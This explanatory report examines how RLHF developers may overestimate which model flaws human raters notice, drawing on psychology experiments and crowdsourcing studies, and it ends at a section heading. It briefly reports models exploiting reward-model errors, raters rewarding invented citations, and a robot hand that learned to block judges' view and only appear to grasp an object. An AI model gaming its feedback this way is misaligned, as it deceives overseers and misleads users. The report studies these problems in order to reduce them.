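# The curse of knowledge in human feedback for AI training: why developers overestimate what raters notice

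## How human feedback is collected and where developers must guess what raters see

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of informed people to overestimate what less informed people know or will notice. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), the economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber took the term from a suggestion by the decision researcher Robin Hogarth. The problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters favour. Developers who set up the rating task tend to know about faults in the model that raters mostly don't, and they have to estimate which of these raters will catch before any ratings come in.

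Suppose a developer has looked up a few dozen of a model's citations and found that the articles don't exist. She writes "prefer the more accurate answer" in the instructions and assumes that raters will catch the invented citations. A rater then compares two answers about a drug's side effects. The answers are nearly the same, but one includes two false references, with surnames, a journal and a year. Nothing on the screen marks them as false. The developer would have checked the references first, but the rater doesn't know that this model makes things up and picks the answer that looks better sourced.

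That case is hypothetical, but something close to it happened at the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. The raters still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, and a dead link is about as easy to expose as a falsehood gets. Bai and colleagues add that they had not expected raters to do much fact-checking. If so, they were not under the curse at all, at least on this point. (They wrote the remark down after seeing the ratings, so it is weak evidence of what they would have predicted.)

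In this report, a developer is anyone who designs a feedback task, writes its guidelines or decides how to use its results. A rater is someone the developer pays to compare, score or label model outputs. Rater guidelines are the written instructions and examples that show raters what to judge and how.

### From ratings to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the AI model against it. OpenAI used this process to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

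Developers first sample several responses to the same prompt from the model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked each rater to rank between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Many developers instead show raters two responses at a time. Ordinary users sometimes compare responses too, as when ChatGPT asks a user to pick between two (*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

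Next comes the reward model, a second model that the developer trains to predict raters' judgments and whose score then serves as the training signal. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. What counts is the difference between two responses, which represents the log odds that a rater will prefer one to the other:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

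This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the common choice for preference data. It predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and that about 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer when it leads by one point. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters until the responses raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they did not choose.

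In the last step, reinforcement learning shifts the AI model towards responses that score well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained hard to score well can exploit errors in the reward model. Developers can then sample new responses, collect new ratings and repeat the training.

People look at answers only during the collection step. In InstructGPT's final stage, the reward model scored responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from human approval, not from ground truth about what is desirable. If raters approve of answers with invented references, no later step verifies those references unless the developer has added a separate check.

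### Four decisions that rest on a guess

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the cost and operational complexity of collection among the two main challenges with preference data. Because developers cannot afford the best of everything, they have to choose which raters to hire, how much time to give them, what to spell out in the guidelines and which checks to pay for.

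On hiring, the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) describes a range from crowdworkers to specialists in the subject, with a general trade-off between the effort of collection and the reliability of the judgments. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened candidates on four things:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of answers
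- the quality of the answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts
- the candidates' own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech

The ranking test may have partly reflected raters' skill at spotting false statements, but none of the four measures tested that skill directly. Leaving out a direct test makes sense only if false statements are easy to spot.

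How long raters spend on an example depends partly on how they are paid. Casper and colleagues observe that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. A rater who spends ten minutes looking for a cited journal article earns less per hour than one who reads both answers and clicks. A developer who thinks invented citations are easy to recognize will see no need to pay for those ten minutes.

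Developers can most easily leave out what they know when they write rating guidelines. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations define a truthful output as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". In the examples, truthful outputs avoid made-up details in summaries and false claims about the world, and they refute the premise when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Anyone who already suspects the model of inventing references will read "making up facts" as covering them. But the excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues print doesn't mention references or explain how to check a fact, so a rater without that suspicion learns the standard but not where the model falls short of it.

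The rating form was more specific, with a yes/no box for hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues define this as making up information on tasks such as summarisation, where the output should stick to the text in the prompt. A rater can find invented information in a summary by comparing it with the source text on the screen, but has to search elsewhere to find out that a journal article was invented. In 2023, Casper and colleagues found no public research on how the framing of instructions affects ratings, so the effect of such differences in wording and layout was largely unknown outside the companies.

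The last item is checks on the raters. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of outputs with a given flaw in which raters notice that flaw. To measure it, a developer needs reference labels, which are judgments she treats as true when scoring the raters. These can come from experts, tests or a known answer. One way to get a known answer is to use a planted error, a flaw that someone puts into an output on purpose to count how often raters find it. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. It equals $1-d$ if every wrong output has exactly one flaw and raters reject an output exactly when they notice its flaw. In real data the false positive rate can differ from $1-d$, since a rater may notice an error and still accept the output.

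Before measuring, the developer has only a predicted detection rate, the value of $d$ she expects. This prediction influences all four decisions, including whether to measure. A developer who is confident that raters see a flaw has little reason to spend money on finding out.

### Why this is not carelessness or disagreement

Teachers have a version of the same problem, called expert blind spot, in which an expert fails to see which steps or features of a task are hard for a beginner. In *Expert Blind Spot*, Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001) attribute it to practice. A beginner works through a task one deliberate step at a time and can remember the steps, whereas an expert performs many of them automatically and remembers fewer of them. They describe a study comparing teachers' expectations with the results of pupils who had finished a year of algebra. Pupils solved fewer than 30% of the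 problems written as equations and more than 50% of the same kind of problem in words. The 39 high school teachers expected the equations to be easier, and their ranking of problems by difficulty did not correlate with the pupils' results. The 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, ranked the problems much more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.73).

Those two groups teach children of different ages, so they differ in more than mathematical knowledge. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* partly addresses that objection. Among 48 trainee teachers, those with more advanced mathematical knowledge were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before story problems, regardless of their programme or what they planned to teach.

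Expert blind spot takes years to develop, whereas the curse of knowledge can begin a minute after someone learns a single fact. The developer in the opening case could have both, since she knows what this particular model does and may have forgotten that checking a reference is a skill.

Rater carelessness is distinct from the curse of knowledge. Casper and colleagues list several reasons why people give poor feedback. Some raters lack time, attention or interest. Others lack information. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because they could not tell the difference from that angle. Other tasks are too hard for the people judging them. All of these lower $d$, whereas the curse of knowledge is the gap between $d$ and what the developer expected it to be. A developer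 who correctly allows for careless raters avoids this error, even if $d$ is low. Developers can still make it with diligent raters by expecting too much of them.

Differences in values are a separate problem from failing to notice errors. Two raters may both spot an invented reference, yet one may think it ruins the answer while the other still finds that answer the more useful of the two. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged the more lenient view when they asked InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness in labelling training data, though they reversed the order for the final evaluations. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among raters and between raters and researchers. But agreement is a poor guide to whether raters noticed an error. *Bridging the Gap* points out that raters can all agree on a judgment and all be mistaken. This can happen when five people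 overlook the same false reference.

### A formula for the developer's error

Camerer and colleagues wrote the curse down as an equation, which they tested on students who knew some companies' actual earnings and had to guess what less informed students had forecast. Let $I_0$ be what the less informed person knows and $I_1$ what the better informed person knows, which includes all of $I_0$ and something more. For an unknown quantity $X$, the two people's best estimates are $E(X|I_0)$ and $E(X|I_1)$. The informed person now has to predict the uninformed person's estimate. Their model is

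$$E[E(X|I_0)\,|\,I_1] = w\,E(X|I_1) + (1-w)\,E(X|I_0)$$

The prediction equals $w$ times the informed estimate plus $(1-w)$ times the uninformed one. The projection weight $w$, a number from 0 to 1, measures how far the prediction leans towards what the predictor knows. At $w=0$ she sets her extra knowledge aside completely, as she should under probability theory, and at $w=1$ she predicts as if everyone else knew what she knows.

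The equation needs one assumption before it can describe flaws in model outputs, namely that someone who has heard about a flaw sees it every time. That is roughly right for some flaws. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, used pairs of nearly identical pictures, one with a helicopter's shadow and one without, and remark that such differences are hard to find but "quite obvious once they are highlighted". It is less right for a subtle error in a proof. With the assumption in place, the informed estimate becomes 1 and the uninformed one becomes the true detection rate:

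$$\text{predicted detection rate} = w + (1-w)\,d$$

This adaptation of Camerer and colleagues' work is original to this report. If raters notice a flaw in 30% of cases ($d = 0.30$), a developer with $w = 0.5$ expects them to notice it in 65% of cases ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.65$). Out of 100 flawed outputs, she expects raters to miss 35, but they miss 70.

The overestimate is $w(1-d)$, so it is largest for the flaws that are hardest to see. With the same $w$ of 0.5, developers predict that raters will notice a flaw 95% of the time when they actually notice it 90% of the time, which is a harmless error. For a flaw that raters notice 10% of the time, developers predict 55%.

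An error of that size can change how many ratings a developer pays for. Suppose she wants several people to rate each output so that at least one notices the flaw, and that they miss flaws independently. At her expected rate of 0.65, two raters per output would catch about 88% of the flawed outputs. At the true rate of 0.30, two raters would catch 51%, and she would need six to reach 88%. Casper and colleagues note that raters' mistakes can be correlated, so six may well be too few.

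The formula can also give the weight from a recorded prediction and a measured $d$: $w = (\text{prediction} - d)/(1-d)$. But one developer's prediction is weak evidence of the effect of knowledge, because she might have said 0.65 out of general optimism about raters, even if she had never heard of the flaw. Isolating that effect requires a comparison with people who predict the same quantity without knowing about the flaw.

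### What would have to be true

The worry about developers and raters breaks down into four claims:

1. Knowing about a flaw inflates people's predictions of how many others will notice it.
2. Raters miss many of the flaws in the outputs that they judge.
3. Developers' inflated predictions shape their guidelines and budgets.
4. The flaws that raters miss distort the reward, and with it the model.

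These claims need different kinds of evidence. Psychologists can test whether knowledge inflates predictions without involving AI. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, people studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. Researchers have also done many counts of the flaws raters miss, using outputs with reference labels. Whether those misses distort the reward can be checked partly by arithmetic and partly by training models and examining the results. The claim about guidelines and budgets is the hardest to test directly, because doing so would require records of what developers expected before they saw any ratings. Without such records, the case that developers misjudge their raters is mostly an inference from students, teachers and other people who are not AI developers.

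One of these claims can also be false while another is true. If raters miss invented citations, the reward will favour them whether or not the developer expected this. The curse of knowledge would explain why nobody paid for a fix, but the developer may instead have known that raters don't check links and decided that having them do so would cost too much.

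## Laboratory experiments on judging what less informed people will notice

Researchers test whether knowledge inflates predictions by asking people to predict how well others will do at a task and telling only some of the predictors the answer. If the predictors are otherwise alike, any difference between the two groups' predictions comes from knowing the answer.

Camerer and colleagues gave 51 students at the Wharton business school investors' reports on eight real companies, with the 1980 earnings left blank, and paid them a dollar for every estimate within 10% of the true figure. Other students received the same reports with the earnings filled in and had to guess the average estimate of the 51. They earned money for guessing it closely, so they had a financial incentive to disregard the actual earnings. Their guesses still leaned away from the uninformed students' estimates and towards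 the actual earnings. Another 31 students made the same guesses without seeing the 1980 figures, and their answers scattered evenly around the correct average, so the informed students' bias evidently came from knowing the earnings.

One of the companies shows how the extra knowledge might distort judgment. Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals firm, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably reduce earnings by less in 1980. A reader who knows that earnings rose by 29 cents will find that remark very telling and may suppose that everyone acted on it, even though it was one remark among many to readers who didn't know. Similarly, a developer who knows that a cited article doesn't exist could overestimate how suspicious its slightly odd journal title will look to raters.

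Camerer and colleagues measured the projection weight $w$ separately for each company and gave no pooled value. They also tested whether competition would remove the bias. Two groups of nine informed students traded assets that paid out the uninformed students' average estimate. Prices settled between the values for no bias ($w=0$) and complete bias ($w=1$), and the data ruled out both extremes. Trading cut the bias in the students' judgments to about half that of students who guessed alone, although the drop was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders seemed to know this about themselves, and they bid and traded slightly more often than the rest, which may have pulled prices towards the right value. AI companies have no such market, so a developer who expects too much of raters doesn't lose money to a colleague who expects less.

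Feedback had no detectable effect on the bias. Among the informed students who guessed alone, the 13 who learned the correct answer after each guess were as biased as the 19 who did not. The groups were small and eight guesses is little training, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

### Spotting what someone else already knows is there

In a popular illustration of the curse, Newton (1990), in *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, had people tap the rhythm of a well-known tune for a listener to identify. The tappers thought the tune would be obvious, but the listeners rarely recognised it. According to *Curse of Expertise*, a page on the management website Think Insights, tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the tunes, and listeners recognised 2.5%. Even if these second-hand figures are exact, they don't show how much of the gap comes from tappers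 hearing the tune in their heads. Measuring that would require a comparison with people who predict listeners' success without knowing which tune it is.

Loewenstein and colleagues' picture experiment is much closer to flaw detection, and it compares predictions made with and without being told the answer. Sixty-six students in a business class watched three 20-second clips, each alternating between two almost identical pictures with a brief white flash in between. The instructions identified the difference in one clip, but for another they mentioned only that there was one. For each clip, the students predicted what percentage of their uninformed classmates would spot the difference, and they earned $10 for a prediction within two percentage points of the true figure.

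Of the uninformed students, 20% spotted the difference. Students predicted 30% on average when they didn't know what the difference was, and 58% when they did. They therefore overestimated their classmates by 10 points even without the knowledge, but the knowledge accounts for 28 of the 38 points by which informed predictions were too high. Taking the uninformed prediction as the baseline gives a $w$ of about 0.40 (this calculation isn't in the paper). If a developer were equally far off about a flaw that raters catch 20% of the time, the developer would expect raters to miss 42 of every 100 flawed outputs, when they would actually miss 80.

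The uninformed students' average prediction of 30% combines two groups with very different predictions. Thirteen of the 66 found the difference without help, and they predicted that 63% of their classmates would find it too, slightly more than students who had read the answer predicted. The 53 who missed it predicted 22%, close to the actual 20%. Working out the answer oneself therefore did not protect against the curse. A developer who discovers a model's bad habit on her own may misjudge how visible it is as badly as a colleague who read about it. The 53 may have been accurate only because both groups assumed that other people were like themselves, and most people did miss this difference. If it had been easy to find, the few who missed it would probably have guessed too low.

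For the remaining clip, students could give up a 50-cent bonus to open an envelope containing the answer, and 19 did. They predicted 55% on average, compared with 35% among those who left the envelope shut, and none of the 19 earned anything for accuracy. This comparison is weaker than the one between assigned conditions because the students chose whether to look. About 5% opened the envelope when it came with the first clip, compared with 40% when it came later. Among students who faced the choice last, after one informed and one uninformed clip, those who opened it predicted slightly more accurately than those who didn't, so some of them may have learned to allow for what they knew.

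People also trust informed predictors more than they should. In another experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 14 students ten minutes to solve a puzzle that required a single insight. Only six solved it, and the average time was 422 seconds even with each failure counted as only ten minutes. Ninety-nine other students predicted how long a solver would take. Those who knew the solution predicted 216 seconds, and those who didn't predicted 281. The payment rule lowered both groups' predictions, because predictors earned a cent for every second they predicted but nothing if their prediction exceeded the solver's time. Since both groups faced the same rule, the 65-second difference still points to the effect of knowing the solution.

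Another 53 students then had to choose one of those predictors, whose earnings would determine their own pay. They expected informed predictors to earn more ($3.43 against $2.77), and 62% chose one. Informed predictors actually earned $1.46 on average, and uninformed ones $1.77. In a sample this small, 62% is only marginally distinguishable from chance, but the students' expectations about earnings are clearer evidence that they thought informed predictors would do better. A company makes a similar choice if it asks the engineer who knows a model's faults best how raters will cope with them.

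Feedback had some effect on this misplaced trust. In a last experiment, 59 students chose six times between sharing the earnings of an informed student from the picture task and those of an uninformed one, with a 10-cent fee for choosing the informed student. From the third round on, they also saw what percentage of people had actually spotted the difference. The share choosing an informed student rose from 22% in the first round to 37% in the second, stood at 34% in the fourth and fell to 19% in the sixth. The students were learning whose predictions to rely on and made none of their own, so the decline doesn't show that people who know an answer can learn to discount it. It therefore doesn't conflict with the earnings experiment of Camerer and colleagues, in which feedback failed.

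### Searching for a flaw and happening upon one

The students who watched the picture clips knew that there was a difference and were looking for it. Raters often compare two answers for general quality with no hint that either contains a particular flaw, and people who aren't looking can miss a lot. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in a scene. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change Blindness*, describe experiments in which a stranger replaced a person's conversation partner during a brief interruption, or in which two people in a photograph exchanged heads while the viewer's eyes were moving. Half of the observers missed these changes, though most people who have never heard of change blindness would probably say that they'd notice them.

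That confidence comes partly from the question. Asking "would you notice if the person you were talking to changed?" reveals the change, so everyone who answers is already informed. The same thing happens when a developer asks a colleague whether raters would notice that a cited article doesn't exist. The colleague then knows about the fake citation when imagining the answer, but the rater won't have been told about it.

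People also seem to underestimate how much deliberate searching helps. *Change blindness blindness*, whose title refers to people's ignorance of their own change blindness, reports that participants missed more changes when they weren't looking for them than when they were, especially in complex scenes. Yet participants predicted that they would do equally well either way. If developers share this belief, they'll see little reason to tell raters which flaws to look for, especially in long and complicated outputs, where a warning might help most. However, the experiments used pictures, and reading an answer closely enough to rate it differs from glancing at a scene.

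### What years of practice add

All of these participants learned an answer minutes before making their predictions. Developers may have worked with a model for months, and good evidence on people with that kind of experience is scarcer. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reviews research in which teachers overestimated what their students knew across many subjects and age groups. Doctors show a related error called hindsight bias, in which people think they could have foreseen what they now know. It amounts to a curse of knowledge about one's own past self. Camerer and colleagues cite research in which public discussions of medical cases led doctors to think the diseases had been easier to diagnose than they were.

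In 1999, the psychologist Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to learn to use a phone. Accounts of her results contradict each other. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the tasks included saving and erasing voicemail, and the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time a beginner would need. But *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that experienced salespeople gave estimates about twice as long as novices actually took, which would be the reverse of the curse.

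The underestimate is much more likely to be right. The blog post repeats another blog's summary, whereas Loewenstein and colleagues cite Hinds to support the claim that people who know a product well overestimate how easily others will understand it. They add that experts predicted worse than people with intermediate experience, which may matter more than the direction of the error. If the same holds for feedback tasks, the best person to ask about raters might be someone who has rated a few hundred outputs but hasn't studied the model's faults. A study of telephones isn't enough evidence to build a process on, but the idea would be easy to test.

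### Predictions that are too high and predictions in the wrong order

People can misjudge others in two ways, with different consequences. Psychologists call it poor calibration when predictions are too high on average, and poor resolution when they fail to distinguish easy items from hard ones.

Suppose raters catch 60% of arithmetic slips, 30% of invented citations and 10% of misquoted sources. A developer with a $w$ of 0.5 for all three flaws will predict 80%, 65% and 55%. Each prediction is too high, so she'll spend too little on checking overall, but she ranks the flaws correctly and will use the checks she does buy on misquoted sources. If she then spends weeks studying misquotations and her $w$ for that flaw alone rises to 0.8, her prediction for it becomes 82%. She now thinks the hardest flaw to notice is the easiest, and will use her checks on invented citations instead. A developer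 whose $w$ is the same for every flaw will always rank them correctly, unless it is exactly 1 and she thinks raters catch everything. Ranking errors must therefore come from something other than a uniform $w$, such as uneven knowledge or noise.

The educational psychologists Jonathan Tullis and Brennen Feder measured both kinds of accuracy in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*. They used 40 trivia questions, of which 100 other students had answered 44% correctly on average, with a range from 2% to 89%. In their first experiment, 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer and predicted what percentage of people would know it without studying. They went through the list three times. As their own score rose from 43% to 88%, their predictions became less accurate on both measures. The average prediction rose from 53% to 57%, further from the actual 44%,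 and the correlation between their predictions and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

That experiment could not separate the effects of learning and repetition, so Tullis and Feder ran it again with a new group and gave the correct answers for only a random half of the questions. For the questions without answers, average predictions stayed within about one percentage point of the truth throughout. For those with answers, predictions in their fitted model were about 6 points too high in the first round and nearly 10 points too high by the third. The random assignment makes this good evidence that knowing an answer inflates the average prediction.

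Although seeing an answer made people's estimates less accurate, it helped them tell hard questions from easy ones. In the first round, the correlation was about 0.55 for questions with answers and 0.44 for questions without. This makes sense because the answer to a trivia question is a clue to its difficulty. Someone who learns that the answer is an obscure river, for example, can guess that few people know it. Going over the questions again made the ranking less accurate in both halves, even when participants learned nothing new.

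Something similar may hold for visual changes. People overestimate how well they'll detect them, but *Metacognitive judgements of change detection predict change blindness* reports, as its title announces, that their judgments still carry information about which changes they'll miss. (*Metacognitive judgements of change detection predict change blindness* is about judgments of one's own performance, which might be easier to get in the right order than other people's.)

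In the algebra studies by Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali and by Nathan and Petrosino, the teachers and trainees who knew more mathematics were worse at judging which problems pupils find hard. Perhaps learning a fact recently mostly raises people's average estimate, while practising a skill for years also makes it harder to tell which parts of it are hard. The evidence for the effect of long practice is thinner, because nobody randomly assigned teachers to know more mathematics.

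### Rival explanations of the error

A common explanation is that people start from their own point of view and adjust away from it, but stop too early because ignoring what they know takes effort. On this account, a developer would better predict what raters notice if she could ignore more of what she knows.

Another explanation is fluency misattribution. An informed person recognises the answer quickly because they have seen it before, but takes that ease for a property of the question. For this idea, Tullis and Feder cite Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004), whose work on the "saw-it-all-along" effect demonstrated hindsight bias in vision. The explanation fits flaws in text rather well. After reading fifty summaries with the same unsupported claim, a developer spots the next one at a glance and takes this as evidence that the claim stands out.

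Tullis and Feder favour a third account, at least for errors of ranking. They think people lack good clues about what others find hard. A person who has never seen a trivia question can use her own struggle with it as a rough guide to how others will do. Once she has learned the answer, she no longer struggles and has no equally good guide.

To test whether people rely too much on their own experience, and increasingly so as they learn, the researchers estimated how strongly each participant's predictions followed that participant's own success and speed in answering, and how strongly the questions' real difficulty followed the same two measures. If people do this, the first estimate should exceed the second by a growing margin. In the first experiment, participants instead reduced their reliance on their own experience faster than it lost its value as a guide to difficulty.

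In their last experiment, Tullis and Feder tried to reduce that reliance directly. The 352 participants studied some questions up to three times and others not at all, which made their own knowledge a poor guide to anyone else's. About half answered each question just before predicting, and the rest made all their predictions before answering any. Predicting first lowered the weight that people gave to their own experience from 0.55 to 0.48, but it did not change how well they ranked the questions (the average correlations were 0.47 and 0.48). The researchers conclude that relying less on one's own knowledge only lets more noise into the predictions.

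That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The weight that would have matched the real difficulty of the questions was about 0.35, so even the participants who predicted first relied on themselves far too much. Predicting first closed only about a third of the gap. This small reduction in self-reliance evidently didn't help, but a full correction might have. The conclusion also doesn't cover predictions that are too high on average. Tullis and Feder say that their data can't separate the explanations of that error, and they found some signs that self-reliance matters there. The overestimate grew with study in both conditions, but somewhat less among people who predicted before answering.

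People who fail to hold back their knowledge need a better way of thinking, while people who lack clues need information, so it matters in practice which account is right. Attempts to change how people think have mostly failed. Tullis and Feder review studies in which neither explicit warnings about the bias nor instructions to take the other person's perspective reduced it. In an auditing study, rewards and penalties didn't help either. Information has worked better. In two older studies, predictions improved considerably once predictors knew something about the experiences of the individuals they were judging. This favours the missing-clue account, though information would also help someone who had failed to adjust.

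### From students to developers

The direction of the error is the finding most likely to apply to developers, who would have to be unusual to escape it altogether. In experiments with company earnings, picture pairs, insight puzzles and trivia, knowing the answer raised predictions or pulled them towards the truth that others lacked. Most of these experiments paid participants for accuracy, and comparisons with uninformed predictors show that optimism alone doesn't explain the error.

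The likely size of the error is much less certain. Knowledge raised predictions by 28 percentage points for the picture pairs but only about 6 to 9 points for trivia. The trivia figure is probably slightly too low, because people already knew nearly 40% of the answers that the experimenters withheld. Loewenstein and colleagues warn against generalising from their tasks. They suggest that the effect varies because the solution to an insight problem seems obvious once revealed, which hides how hard it was to find. When a trivia answer surprises people, however, they can infer that few others will know it.

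A summary that contradicts its source resembles the picture pairs, because the contradiction is hard to overlook once someone has pointed it out. An invented citation is closer to trivia. The developer had to look it up herself, and remembering her surprise could help her realize that raters won't see it. This would fit Bai, Jones and colleagues' remark that they had not expected much fact-checking. If the comparison is sound, the curse should be strongest for flaws that raters could in principle see for themselves, and developers may be more realistic about flaws that require outside research. Researchers could easily test this guess by asking developers to predict whether raters will notice each kind of flaw.

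Other differences between the laboratory and the office could make developers' predictions worse or better than the students'. The students predicted the performance of people much like themselves, often their own classmates. Developers predict for raters who may have a different education, a different first language and a few minutes per item, which makes the raters' view harder to imagine. Developers have also known about the flaw for longer. Tullis and Feder suspect that their participants could discount what they knew because they remembered learning it a few minutes earlier, and that the bias would be worse in people who had forgotten where their knowledge came from. On the other hand, developers have more at stake than a few dollars, and they can discuss their predictions with colleagues. Many have also read raters' comments, and this sort of information about particular people has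 improved predictions before.

The students also received very little training, and a developer who runs feedback tasks for years might learn what raters miss. But she would need to find out how often she was wrong, and she can't learn that from ordinary ratings, which record only which answer a rater preferred. If the rater overlooked a flaw, the record looks the same as if there had been none, unless someone has made reference labels or planted errors. The 13 students in the earnings experiment had better feedback, with the exact right answer after every guess, and still didn't improve. Even a developer who gets a measured detection rate may learn less from it than she should, because of hindsight bias. Camerer and colleagues point out that people recall their earlier forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. A developer who expected raters to catch 65% of flaws and then reads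 that they caught 30% may sincerely remember having expected about 40%, unless she wrote the number down.

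## Field experiments on task instructions for raters

A developer's expectations of raters also shape the instructions she writes for them. Researchers have compared versions of instructions on paid workers, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short, low-paid tasks. Their experiments give fairly good evidence that people who know what they want write instructions that mislead workers who don't share that knowledge. It is much less clear whether the writers notice, because hardly any researchers have asked them.

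### Revising a task after a few workers have tried it

Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017), in *Prototype Tasks*, suspected that task designers were responsible for poor results on Mechanical Turk, which buyers of work there often blame on lazy or careless workers. They cite Hinds for the claim that these designers, as experts, underestimate how difficult a task is. They proposed a small pilot in which three to seven workers try a few items and comment on the design, so the designer can revise it before the full release.

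To test this, the researchers recruited seven experienced designers, each of whom wrote three tasks. One asked workers to classify ten websites as for, against or neutral on legalising marijuana. Another asked them to copy the text on a web page that answered a search query such as "dog body temperature", and the third asked them to summarise a YouTube video. The tasks had known traps. For example, workers might not know how to classify a newspaper that neutrally reports a court ruling in favour of legalisation, and they tend to copy a whole block of text when the designer wants a single number. The researchers showed the designers the expected results in advance, so the curse of knowledge should appear because the designers knew the right answers and the workers didn't.

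After the pilots, the researchers ran the original and revised versions side by side and assigned workers to them at random. The designers then compared the results in pairs without knowing which version had produced each one. They preferred the results of the revised version 51 times and those of the original 31 times.

Gaikwad and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, and argue that a significant result from only seven people implies a large effect. But their test treats the 82 choices, not the seven people, as independent observations. Choices by the same designer are probably correlated, since a designer who is good at revising will tend to improve all three of her tasks. A correlation of only about 0.03 would make the result non-significant (this calculation isn't in the paper). Even if all 82 choices were independent, the true preference for revised tasks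 could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 73%.

The experiment also had no group of designers who revised their tasks without feedback. Rereading a draft the next day might have helped just as much. The random assignment weakly supports the claim that the same pool of workers produces better results when the design improves, and so that some bad work is the designer's fault. It doesn't show that designers thought their first drafts were clear, because nobody recorded whether they did. Nearly half of the workers' comments (49%) concerned the interface and accessibility rather than vague wording, missing examples or bad grammar, and designers can leave a page hard to use without knowing too much about the subject.

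### Asking workers to look for ambiguous cases

Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021, *In Search of Ambiguity*) had workers look for problems before any labelling began, whereas workers in an ordinary pilot comment on the problems they happen to meet. They first read the draft instructions, searched the internet for images that the instructions didn't clearly cover, and gave each a short name such as "toy dog". The designer then decided how to label the most useful cases. Her decisions went into the guidelines, which other workers used to label the actual images.

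The researchers tested this with three questions that hardly seem to need instructions, such as "Is there a dog in this image?" They gave each question two possible meanings, which made six tasks. The 40 images included wolves, cartoons, robots, statues and a hot dog. Nine workers labelled images under each version of the guidelines. The table shows how often they gave the answer the designer wanted.

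| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Named cases with rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Dog: wolves and foxes count too | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues, objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
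| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Average accuracy across the six tasks rose from 72% without examples to 78% with random examples and 89% with rulings. The gain was largest where the intended meaning was least obvious, and close to zero where workers would have guessed it without help. Rulings also helped workers label cases that the rulings didn't mention. In the task where wolves count as dogs, workers without examples labelled stuffed toys correctly only 22% of the time, while workers who read that robot dogs don't count labelled every stuffed toy correctly.

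These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect from an ordinary batch of work, because the researchers filled the test with ambiguous images, deliberately chose some odd meanings, and acted as the designers themselves.

The researchers who designed the task were looking for ambiguity but still failed to foresee some readings. One worker submitted a photograph of a man as an ambiguous case of a dog. The researchers took it for spam until they realised that he was the reality television star known as "Dog the Bounty Hunter". Another worker labelled a Chihuahua "toy dog", and the researchers had to look up the term, which refers to small breeds. Some workers even misread the request for ambiguous images and sent optical puzzles like those an image search for "ambiguous image" returns. The researchers wanted images that might or might not count as pictures of dogs.

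The researchers may also have misjudged which meanings workers would find natural. They listed "animals that resemble dogs" as the more intuitive meaning of "fake dog", yet without examples workers got only 48% of those labels right, compared with 79% for cartoons, toys and statues. The researchers would then have predicted the order wrongly, as the algebra teachers did. However, they later count the same task among the less intuitive ones, so the first description may be a slip.

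A developer who dismisses an odd answer as spam, as the researchers nearly did, loses evidence that her instructions can be read another way. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, write that designers often don't notice flaws in their tasks and treat the resulting poor work as malicious. A curse of knowledge would look like this, but they assert the pattern without measuring it.

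Hiring more raters doesn't solve the problem if they all misread the instructions in the same way. With random examples, workers were right on only about 42% of the ambiguous images in both the wolf and lookalike tasks, and the majority of nine workers chose the wrong answer.

### How often instructions are faulty

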